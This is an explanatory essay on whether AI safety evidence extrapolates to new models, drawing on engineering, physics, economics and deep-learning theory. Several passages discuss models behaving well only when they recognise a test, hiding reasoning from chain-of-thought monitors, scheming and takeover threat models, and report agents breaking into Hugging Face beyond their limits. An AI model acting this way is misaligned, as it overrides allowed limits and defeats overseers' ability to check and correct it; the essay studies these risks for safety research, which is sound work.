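Both shuttle accidents involved organisational failures that no equation would have fixed. Engineers raised the right concern while there was still time to act, but managers treated past success as evidence of safety. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA justified continuing to fly despite foam loss partly by the absence of serious damage in 112 flights. Even if all those flights were alike, the rule of three shows only that such damage occurs on fewer than about 3 per cent of flights. Feynman found that managers had been similarly overconfident before the Challenger accident, putting the chance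 of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 when working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Staying within the tested range protects an AI developer less than it protects a rocket engineer. An O-ring behaves the same way on a test bench as in a rocket at the same temperature and pressure, but a language model may behave differently in use because it can recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect alignment scores were misleading for this reason.

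Materials such as rubber, foam and steel also change slowly, so engineers can spend decades learning how they fail. An AI developer may replace a model within months and change its training data, RL tasks and tools at the same time. The new model might be no larger than the last and still differ in ways that matter more than size, much as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was shorter than the Golden Gate Bridge but behaved very differently in the wind.

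In other respects AI developers have an easier job. NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from before Challenger, whereas a developer can run millions of conversations without risking anyone's life. Investigators had to fire foam at spare wing panels to reconstruct Columbia's accident, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model that misbehaved and run it again on the same inputs. If the failure involved other agents or live websites, the developer has to recreate those too, and the model could detect from any flaw in the recreated environment that it is being tested.

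## Why might a theory hold where a fitted law breaks?

A theory can hold where a fitted law breaks because it includes the causes of a result, so we can calculate what happens when one of them changes. A theory still fails if it leaves out a cause that matters, as deflection theory did at Tacoma Narrows. Some fitted laws are more dependable than this argument suggests, and AI researchers disagree about how far they can rely on the ones in their field.

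### A gas that turns into a liquid

The ideal gas law began as a set of fitted laws. In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle found that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, and later experimenters measured how pressure rises with temperature. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules), the combined law is

$$P=\frac{RT}{V}$$

where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the temperature above absolute zero and *R* a constant. The law is very accurate for thin gases. For argon at 0°C and atmospheric pressure, the error is about 0.1 per cent.

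The law can't predict condensation. If we slowly compress thin steam at 100°C, its pressure rises to one atmosphere and stays there while the steam turns to water, which takes up about 1,600 times less space. In the formula, the pressure keeps rising as the volume shrinks, whatever value we choose for *R*.

Nineteenth-century physicists derived the same law by treating a gas as points that bounce off the walls and never affect one another. The derivation revealed two assumptions that must fail in a dense gas, because real molecules take up room and attract each other, though it didn't make the formula any more accurate. Johannes van der Waals replaced both assumptions in his 1873 dissertation. Montelius (1910) explained in the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* that the dissertation tried to account for departures from the simple gas laws.

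Van der Waals subtracted a volume *b* for the space that the molecules fill. He then considered a molecule about to hit the wall, which its neighbours pull back. The number of molecules near the wall and the number pulling on each of them are both proportional to the density, so attraction lowers the pressure in proportion to the density squared:

$$P=\frac{RT}{V-b}-\frac{a}{V^2}$$

When the volume is large, both corrections become negligible and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. At high temperatures the pressure still rises steadily as we compress the gas. At low temperatures it rises, falls for a stretch and then rises steeply. In the falling stretch, a slight squeeze would lower the pressure and the gas would keep collapsing, so the fluid cannot stay uniform and separates into liquid and gas. James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1875 how to find the pressure at which this happens.

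The falling stretch disappears at the critical temperature, above which no amount of pressure will produce a separate liquid. At that point the first and second derivatives of pressure with respect to volume are both zero, which gives

$$V_c=3b,\qquad T_c=\frac{8a}{27Rb},\qquad P_c=\frac{a}{27b^2}$$

We can estimate the critical temperature from measurements on thin gas alone. When *V* is large, the equation becomes approximately

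$$\frac{PV}{RT}\approx 1+\frac{1}{V}\left(b-\frac{a}{RT}\right)$$

For argon, the quantity in brackets is about −21.7 cubic centimetres per mole at 0°C and −4.2 at 100°C. Solving for *a* and *b* gives a critical temperature of about 121 kelvin (−152°C), while the true value is 151 kelvin. The 20 per cent error is large, but the forecast is for temperatures more than 100 degrees below either measurement, and for a change from gas to liquid that the ideal gas law can't represent. The evidence for that change was a 0.1 per cent error in the ideal gas law, which someone checking the law's fit would have ignored.

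The theory's other numbers are also rough. The constants *a* and *b* cancel out of the ratio *P<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub>*/*RT<sub>c</sub>*, which should be 0.375 for every substance. The measured ratio is about 0.29 for argon, 0.27 for carbon dioxide and 0.23 for water. In 1899 Conrad Dieterici proposed a different equation that also accounts for the attraction between molecules and the space they take up. It gives a better ratio, 0.27, but a worse critical temperature for argon, 102 kelvin. Both equations predict that a cold, dense gas will condense, but at different temperatures and pressures.

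Van der Waals was explaining a known fact, since Thomas Andrews had already found carbon dioxide's critical point by experiment. A stricter test came later, with helium. According to the Nobel Prize's *Johannes Diderik van der Waals*, van der Waals proposed in 1880 that a gas can be fully described once its critical temperature is known. Before anyone had liquefied helium, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used this idea to estimate its critical temperature at 5 or 6 kelvin. He liquefied it in 1908, and the accepted value is now 5.2 kelvin.

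### Regularities that fail when someone relies on them

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain, because air pressure drives both the reading and the weather. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes causal relations from regularities like this one by their invariance under intervention. A relation is invariant in this sense if it still holds when someone changes one quantity from outside without affecting the outcome in any other way.

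An invariant law holds only within limits, and it doesn't have to be derived from theory. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the stretch, until we pull so hard that the spring permanently deforms. Robert Hooke established this in the seventeenth century by hanging weights on springs, without knowing about the forces between atoms. His fitted law was dependable because he had changed the load himself and watched the result.

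By this standard, some AI curves are much better than others. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the number of parameters and training tokens for each of their models, so their scaling law describes what happens when a developer changes those two quantities. A trend in misbehaviour across a company's successive models is more like the barometer example, because several possible causes change together, as size and current do in the tokamak data.

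Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. In 1958 A. W. Phillips had found that British wages rose faster in years when unemployment was low, and some economists concluded that a government could accept slightly higher inflation in return for permanently lower unemployment. But workers and firms set wages and prices partly according to the inflation they expect. A simple model is

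$$\pi=\pi^{e}+(u^{*}-u)$$

where π is inflation, π<sup>*e*</sup> is expected inflation, *u* is unemployment and *u*\* is the rate at which inflation stays steady, all in per cent. Suppose *u*\* is 5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. A government that holds unemployment at 4 per cent gets inflation of 3 per cent in the first year, as the old curve predicts. If people then expect whatever inflation they saw the year before, it rises to 4 per cent in the second year and 7 per cent in the fifth. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9 per cent and unemployment of 8.5 per cent, which should not have occurred together if the curve were stable.

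Lucas concluded that economists should build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. His logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much a policy change will alter a fitted relationship in any given case. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the evidence in 1995 and found little sign that this effect had mattered much in practice.

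Safety tests are vulnerable in a similar way if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose each training run has a 10 per cent chance of producing a sound model, and a test passes every sound model and catches 90 per cent of flawed ones. A developer who trains once, and gives up if the model fails, releases a flawed model 9 per cent of the time. If the developer instead retrains until a model passes, the chance of releasing a flawed one rises to 47 per cent, even though the test is equally accurate.

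A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan called Bumpers, which relies on about half a dozen separate checks and repeated trial and error. The post acknowledges that using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that the detector misses. The comparison with economics is even closer for models that recognise tests, because they can respond to being measured, as Lucas's workers respond to policy.

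### When the details don't matter

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright reversed the usual ranking of laws in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), arguing that phenomenological laws, the fitted kind, describe real things more accurately than fundamental laws do. For example, Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but it doesn't give the total force if they are also electrically charged. Physicists have to combine several laws, add approximations and correct the result with measurements before it describes anything real.

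For example, the standard scientific equation for the properties of water and steam has 56 fitted terms in its main part. Within the measured range it is far more accurate than van der Waals's theoretical equation, so an engineer designing a power station would be foolish to use van der Waals's instead.

Cartwright's argument also applies outside the measured range, because confidence that a theory works where nobody has successfully applied it is an extrapolation. In later work she considers a banknote blowing around a city square, an example she took from Otto Neurath. Most physicists believe that the laws of mechanics determine where it lands, but nobody has a model that can predict this.

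A second reply comes from physics, where some large-scale laws hold whatever the microscopic details. As the temperature *T* rises towards the critical temperature *T<sub>c</sub>*, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks in proportion to (*T<sub>c</sub>* − *T*)<sup>β</sup>. In van der Waals's theory β is 1/2. Experiments give about 0.326 for very different fluids, and certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent. Moving a hundred times closer to the critical temperature reduces the difference tenfold in the theory but only about 4.5-fold in reality.

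Physicists call this universality. Kenneth Wilson explained it in the 1970s with a method that averages a material over larger and larger regions. Most microscopic details matter less with each step, until only a few features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, affect the exponent. Someone who had measured the exponent in ten fluids could therefore have trusted it in an eleventh without knowing anything about its molecules.

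But the critical temperature differs between substances, and is 5 kelvin for helium and 647 kelvin for water. For safety, we often most need to know where a change will happen, and that can depend on details that don't affect the exponent.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet applies the idea to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If the features of intelligence that matter for alignment are universal, meaning that they arise for basic reasons in any sufficiently intelligent system, researchers could study them in today's models and be reasonably confident that they will persist in larger ones. If they aren't, Murfet thinks developers will have to get lucky, and stay lucky as models grow. Nobody has shown whether these features are universal. The regular behaviour of pretraining loss doesn't settle the question, because loss could be universal even if honesty isn't.

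### What steam engines needed

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues from the history of steam power that safety engineering eventually needs theory. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich, killing ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron in place of cast iron. Over the following decades, physicists developed thermodynamics, which explained why engines became more efficient at higher temperatures and pressures. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's AI systems and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and expects that evaluations alone will eventually fall short.

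The technical reason, given in *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), is that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. A developer who looks only at test scores can't tell such networks apart, just as someone without a theory can't predict from measurements of thin argon alone that the gas will condense.

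This technical argument is stronger than the historical one. The committee's recommendations came from experience, and they came before thermodynamics. A boiler bursts when the stress in its wall exceeds the strength of the metal. For a thin cylinder of radius *r* and wall thickness *t*, the stress is

$$\sigma=\frac{Pr}{t}$$

so doubling both the pressure and the radius quadruples it. This follows from balancing forces and requires no theory of heat, and engineers still have to find the strength of the metal by testing it. Boiler makers needed to understand how boilers fail, which is a much smaller task than understanding everything about steam. AI developers might likewise be able to explain one kind of failure without a full theory of deep learning.

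Murfet, one of Hoogland's co-authors, also makes a more limited claim about thermodynamics. Engineers didn't need it to build steam engines, but it helped them once engines became too complex for tinkering, and they probably needed it for rockets. He also warns that a theory of scaling laws could help developers build more capable models, so better understanding could hasten the danger as well as help control it.

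Steam engines can also illustrate the opposite conclusion. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a researcher at Anthropic, uses a scale of difficulty from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. At the "steam engine" level, alignment is easy because developers can detect each problem and train it away. The next level up is the Apollo programme, and the researcher sees little evidence against it because every misaligned model so far has been easy to catch. For harder cases, the essay calls for a science of generalisation, which would predict from a training method how a model will behave where nobody can check. Researchers could develop this science on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, since they would already know the right answer.

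Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention nuclear reactors, which are a better example than boilers. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium produces *k* new ones on average. A neutron from an outside source then leads to a total of

$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, and at 1 the reaction sustains itself. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor layer by layer and tracked a quantity, based on the inverse of the neutron count, that would reach zero at this point. They could estimate how many layers they needed before they got there. The estimate was an extrapolation from measurements, but the theory told them which quantity to plot and why something drastic would happen at zero. No AI developer has a comparable quantity for the onset of dangerous behaviour.

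Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. Their argument implies that developers should want a theory, but it doesn't settle what developers should do without one.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky expect the most important change of regime to come when AI systems become capable enough to reshape the world. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not.

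He argues that many different training tasks teach the same general skills of accurate thinking and planning, so those skills transfer, but that nothing similar draws a system's goals towards what its developers want. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but doesn't correct a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Both writers point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. The skills it produced were general enough to take people to the Moon, but people also use contraception, which works against reproduction.

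If this is right, good results before the turn provide little reassurance. Soares imagines a company that concludes alignment was easy because it has trained its models to accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, but all of these successes come from before the turn. Yudkowsky also expects rapid gains in capability to break several safeguards at about the same time, which would leave no chance to repair them one by one.

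*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't test how an AI system will behave once it could overpower humanity if it tried. They can only test it earlier, while it has no realistic chance of succeeding. Similarly, making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town, with the townspeople watching, reveals little about how he would behave with an army. A developer could trick a weak model into believing it could overpower humanity, but a model that falls for the trick differs from one that really could.

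The supplement doesn't claim that every successful theory would be enough. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but fails near the speed of light. A spacecraft travelling at 90 per cent of that speed needs about three times the energy his equations give. One of the few early warnings was a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a regulator who refuses to approve an interstellar mission because of that anomaly, and they doubt that a real regulator would dare to. The argon example supports them, since a very small error can be the only visible sign of a new regime. But most small errors aren't signs of one, and without the better theory a regulator can't know which ones are.

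Their case depends heavily on the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky calls our only example of an optimising process producing general intelligence. AI developers can inspect their results and change their methods, which natural selection couldn't do. Soares accepts that this gives people a better chance, though he doesn't think current proposals use the advantage well.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove false. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replies that models may not attempt a takeover until they know they could succeed, so their good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test in time. Soares admits that this is an inconvenient property of his view. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change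 his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make the same complaint about the claim that new abilities will keep emerging with scale. They argue that the scaling law for loss is falsifiable but that this broader claim is not, because nobody specifies which abilities will appear or when.

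The most relevant discussion is under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, where one alignment researcher expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable and more widely used than the last. The researcher argues that if some of them were inclined to deceive people and pursue their own goals, their failures would grow and be noticed well before a catastrophe. Another participant replies that even with gradual progress, developers must still apply lessons from recoverable failures to a situation where failure is final. A third points out that a difference in conditions may not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

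Both sides can accept that the conditions will change, but they disagree about whether having a real chance of success would change what a model does. That is a question about causes, and it can't be answered by fitting a curve to earlier models. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. The claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities is more plausible if people keep correcting a system as it learns than if it learns mostly on its own.

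### Relying on evidence without a theory

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has argued for two positions that look opposed. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, he lists four occasions when more of something led to a new kind of behaviour. Cheap data storage made machine learning practical around 1995, and greater computing power did the same for deep neural networks around 2015. In 2020 GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2021 researchers reported "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly after perhaps a hundred times more training. The gaps between these dates are 20, 5 and 1 years, and extrapolating them suggests that trends will break more often. Steinhardt acknowledges that his examples may be biased towards recent ones.

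He has also argued that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, even across such breaks. In 2013 researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and this weakness has persisted through large changes in how developers build and train networks. In his example from biology, scientists studied viruses that infect bacteria, and many of their discoveries about genes also hold for humans, who have some 30 trillion cells.

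The two positions are compatible if a measured quantity can change abruptly while the process behind it stays the same. Steinhardt thinks that findings generalise because of some underlying mechanism, which researchers often recognise only afterwards. He therefore assumes that they can tell which findings will generalise before they understand the mechanism. One reader questioned this by imagining aliens who studied only bacteria and concluded that humans reproduce by splitting in two. The biologists already knew a good deal about humans, but nobody has yet seen the systems that AI safety researchers most want to predict. Steinhardt also agrees that measurements would be unreliable on a deceptive AI much smarter than people, so his approach depends on never creating one.

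OpenAI's chief scientist is less confident that theory will arrive in time. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that being able to check alignment methods empirically is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. Anthropic's Bumpers plan takes a similar position and largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

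Pachocki's own examples show how unevenly training can generalise. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits on what they were supposed to do. Their values transferred only partly, so the incident doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about the sharp left turn.

Pachocki's position assumes that developers can measure what matters and that they will slow down when they can't. He acknowledges that the first assumption is weak. OpenAI's main tool is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and he reports that the company can rely on it less and less. As for slowing down, he wants widely mandated safety standards and expects voluntary slowdowns, but he doesn't control either.

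The case for this kind of monitoring is itself a small theory. If training rewards only the results of a model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions when it reasons. Like van der Waals, we can ask which assumptions will fail. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any down. We can look for such weaknesses by examining the argument for why monitoring worked, whereas a long record of success would not have revealed them in advance.

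## What can theories of deep learning predict now?

Theories of deep learning can predict how to adjust some training settings as a network grows. They can also explain why loss falls as a power law in simplified models. Researchers are starting to predict how reinforcement learning spreads common behaviors. No theory yet gives a useful bound on how often a large model will do something rare and harmful.

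### Learning mechanics

The broadest case for optimism comes from Simon and colleagues, who base their proposed "learning mechanics" on five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions.
- Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- Some large-scale measurements, such as loss, follow simple laws.
- Researchers can separate the effects of individual training settings.
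- Very different networks often behave in the same way.

A modern network has hundreds of billions of interacting parameters, which is one reason to doubt that theory can predict its behavior. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this complexity, because nothing about training is hidden. Engineers choose the equations that update the network and can record every weight at every step, which few other sciences can match. Physicists have already handled complexity on this scale. They derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles, and it still works for the finite number in a real container. But Simon and colleagues concede that developers found today's training methods mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

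One of the solvable cases shows what a good theory could offer. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out in 2013 how a deep linear network learns. This network only multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. If it has two tables and starts from small, suitably aligned weights, its task splits into separate patterns. The network's grasp *a* of a pattern with strength *s* in the data then follows

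$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

in suitable units of time. Growth is slow while *a* is small, then speeds up, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. Starting from *a*<sub>0</sub>, the network is halfway there after a time of ln(*s*/*a*<sub>0</sub> − 1)/2*s*. If *a*<sub>0</sub> is 0.001, that takes 3.5 units for a pattern of strength 1, 6.2 for one of strength 0.5 and 23 for one of strength 0.1. The patterns appear one after another, each quite suddenly, although nothing about the training changes.

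Someone who knew the strengths could therefore predict every jump. Nobody has a list of such patterns or their strengths for a language model, so for real models the result mainly explains why sudden jumps need not be mysterious.

Theory also predicts the curvature at which training becomes unstable, and this prediction works in realistic networks. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *h*, the loss is about ½*hw*², where *w* is the distance from the bottom. A training step with learning rate η changes *w* to (1 − η*h*)*w*. If *h* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In experiments that use the whole dataset for every step, the largest curvature rises during training and then hovers at about 2/η. Theorists can explain why it stops there but can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

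Simon and colleagues want a finished theory to meet seven requirements, one of which is that its limits be explicit. They expect theirs to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Those failures are an acceptable tradeoff for predicting averages well, but they are a more serious problem for safety, because attackers look for special cases and developers have to worry about them too.

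### A learning rate for a bigger network

The clearest practical success is maximal update parametrisation, a set of rules that Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived and published in 2021. Developers can use the rules to tune settings on a small network and then apply those settings to a wider one.

Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the signal from each of the *n* neurons in the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results. The number *n* is the layer's width. Engineers want this sum, and how much a training step changes it, to stay about the same size as the network gets wider. If the change is too small, the layer hardly learns, and if it's too large, training becomes unstable.

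At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and their sum grows only as √*n*. Engineers compensate by making the starting weights proportional to 1/√*n*.

Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, every weight at first moves by about the learning rate η, so the sum changes by about η*n*. If η is 0.001, the change is 0.1 in a layer of width 100 and 10 in a layer of width 10,000, where it would be ten times as large as a signal of size 1. To keep the change constant, the learning rate for hidden layers must be proportional to 1/*n*. The first layer keeps the same rate at every width, because its number of inputs doesn't grow.

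The last layer needs its own rule. If its starting weights are proportional to 1/√*n*, a very wide network can fit its training data while its internal representations barely change. Theorists call this "lazy" training. It is easy to analyse but leaves out much of what makes deep learning work. Making the last layer's starting weights proportional to 1/*n* forces the rest of the network to change more. Simon and colleagues compare lazy training to stretching a material slightly, and the other kind to deforming it permanently.

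In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the rules by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run, and the resulting model did better than OpenAI's published model of the same size.

The derivation shows how the best learning rate should change with width, but engineers still have to find that rate by experiment on the small model. Similarly, Froude could use similarity to scale up a ship's waves but not to predict how large they would be.

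Later experiments also corrected an assumption behind maximal update parametrisation. The original derivation stated its assumption that weight changes line up closely with the signals passing through them, so Katie Everett and colleagues knew what to test. For *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), they trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that the best rules often depended on a weaker assumption, and that an older scheme with a suitable learning rate for each layer could outperform maximal update parametrisation.

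How to scale depth is less settled. Engineers can stabilise a very deep network by scaling down each layer's contribution in proportion to either 1/depth or 1/√depth. The two choices lead to different solutions, and Simon and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which is more important to study. All this work rests on the belief that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues say this belief would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that no other method could provide.

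These rules remove one reason why a fitted curve behind a safety claim might bend. Badly tuned small models can give the curve the wrong slope, as we saw with Kaplan's scaling law. But the rules are the same whether a model is trained on medical textbooks or malicious software, so we can't use them to predict whether it will be dangerous.

### Deriving the power law

Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully derived a scaling law in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They began with the data. We can describe any collection of images or text by its independent directions of variation, ordered from the largest to the smallest. In a set of photographs, overall brightness might vary a great deal and fine texture very little. The list of variances is called the spectrum, and in natural data it often falls roughly as a power law:

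$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

where λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the variance in direction *i*. A model with *N* parameters can capture about *N* directions at best. The error that remains is the sum of the variances it misses:

$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\int_N^\infty x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx=\frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law in model size. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters reduces the error to 78 per cent of its previous value. Similarly, *D* training examples can determine only about *D* directions, so the error from limited data falls as *D*<sup>−α</sup>.

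Because the two exponents are equal, the best strategy is to increase parameters and data in the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues had already reached that conclusion by experiment, and Besiroglu's refitted exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are nearly equal. The agreement is encouraging, though the derivation came after the measurements. A real spectrum follows its power law only up to some point, and the derivation implies that the model's performance levels off beyond it. No one could learn this from a fitted curve, and no one has located that point for the text that language models train on.

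Predicting the exponent is harder. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued in 2020 that it should be about 4/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the data locally. Kaplan's 2020 law had an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies about 53 dimensions, while the refitted exponent of 0.348 implies about 11. The models were trained on different text, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of curve, since only the refitted law includes an irreducible loss. Theorists can hardly test a derived exponent while the measured value depends so much on how researchers fit it.

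Simon and colleagues cite Francesco Cagnetta and co-authors (2026), who derive the exponent for training data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how much each additional token of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their tests used small models and two modest collections of text, so this is still far from a prediction for a leading model.

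Even a complete derivation of the loss curve might reveal nothing about what a model can do. The network that Maloney and his co-authors analysed has fixed, random internal features and trains only its last layer. It produces the right power law without learning any useful representation of its data. Similarly, if we trained a large model on meaningless sequences with the same spectrum as English, its loss would fall along a similar curve as it became very good at predicting those sequences.

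A spectrum describes only how pairs of quantities vary together, but many useful relationships involve three or more. Suppose two switches are set at random, and a lamp is on only when exactly one switch is up. The lamp has no correlation with either switch, but the two switches together determine whether it is on. In a theory based only on pairs, the lamp would be indistinguishable from noise. Code, arithmetic and plans contain many such relationships.

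The derivation also treats training examples as interchangeable. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that keeping only well-chosen examples can make error fall faster than a power law, so this assumption no longer holds once a developer starts to select data carefully. When its assumptions do hold, the derivation is a good reason to expect a loss curve to keep its shape at a larger scale, but it doesn't help to establish that loss tracks harm.

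### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals more directly with what a network has learned. Many different weight settings give nearly the same loss, and the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how plentiful they are. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

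$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

If a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the acceptable weights span an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> and λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance ε 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first interval a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. A low λ means many settings of the weights are almost equally good, and such a solution counts as simple in this theory. λ is half the number of parameters in a textbook statistical model, but it is usually far lower in neural networks because many combinations of weights produce the same function.

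Simplicity matters because learning trades it off against accuracy. For an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by the evidence for it, Watanabe showed that the preferred solution has the lowest value of approximately

$$F=nL+\lambda\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 20 higher. The more accurate solution wins only when 0.01*n* exceeds 20 ln *n*, which happens at about 20,000 examples. So the theory predicts an abrupt change of regime and says when it will come. The difficulty is that someone has to know about the second solution in advance.

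Edmund Lau and colleagues devised a way to estimate the coefficient of a trained network in 2023. A program starts from the trained weights and makes many small random moves, while following the slope of the loss and staying close to where it began. If *ΔL* is the average increase in loss along the way, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n\,\Delta L}{\ln n}$$

An average increase of 0.001 with a million examples gives a coefficient of about 72. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true values they could calculate. In other networks nobody knows the true value, and the estimate depends on settings such as the size of the moves.

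In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used these estimates to follow the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the coefficient levelled off or turned, then examined what the model had learned in each. It first learned which tokens commonly follow one another, then longer common phrases, and then how to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text. Some of these changes were hard to see on the loss curve. The estimate could therefore alert a developer that a model has changed internally, but only during or after the change, and someone still has to work out what has changed.

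Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to turn this into a science of alignment. They argue that the training data shapes a network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Most alignment methods change the data or the feedback, so they influence that structure only indirectly. A theory connecting data to structure might let a developer predict behaviour that tests don't cover.

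Suppose one solution behaves honestly, another behaves well only when its input suggests a check is likely, and the training examples never distinguish them. Their losses are then equal, so under Watanabe's formula learning favors whichever has the lower coefficient. More examples of the same kind strengthen this preference, because the difference in *F* grows with ln *n*. The developer would need examples on which the two solutions differ.

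No one can yet calculate which of two such solutions a large model would learn. The formula describes an ideal learner, but real training follows one path from one starting point and can produce a solution that the ideal learner would not produce. Also, most of the transitions that researchers have studied closely occur in small models trained on fairly simple tasks.

### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

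A newer group of theories makes predictions about behaviour itself. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it had shifted its priority from testing current models to studying how scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend) might arise in future ones. Its reason was that evaluations can't tell us what the next generation of models will do. In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks down the change in a trait's frequency during RL into the training pressures behind it. They verified it in several RL pipelines and models.

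The simplest version of this accounting is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. Suppose one training update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor *w*, which averages 1 over all responses. Let *T* be 1 for responses with some trait and 0 for the rest. The share of responses with the trait then changes by the average of (*w* − 1)*T*, which is the covariance of the two:

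$$\Delta\bar T=\operatorname{Cov}(w,T)$$

A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself if it is more common in rewarded responses than in others. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and 30 per cent of the correct answers but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones begin with a greeting. Overall, 18 per cent of answers begin with a greeting. An update that multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.15 and of wrong ones by 0.9 raises this to 19.2 per cent. If training continues in the same way until every answer is correct, the share will level off at 30 per cent.

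*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a simple model, a table of probabilities for a fixed list of actions. It keeps the reward function the same and varies only how common the trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with the quality of an action. The trait's frequency changed quite differently across these settings, and the Price equation tracked the changes very well. When no action displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't rise or fall.

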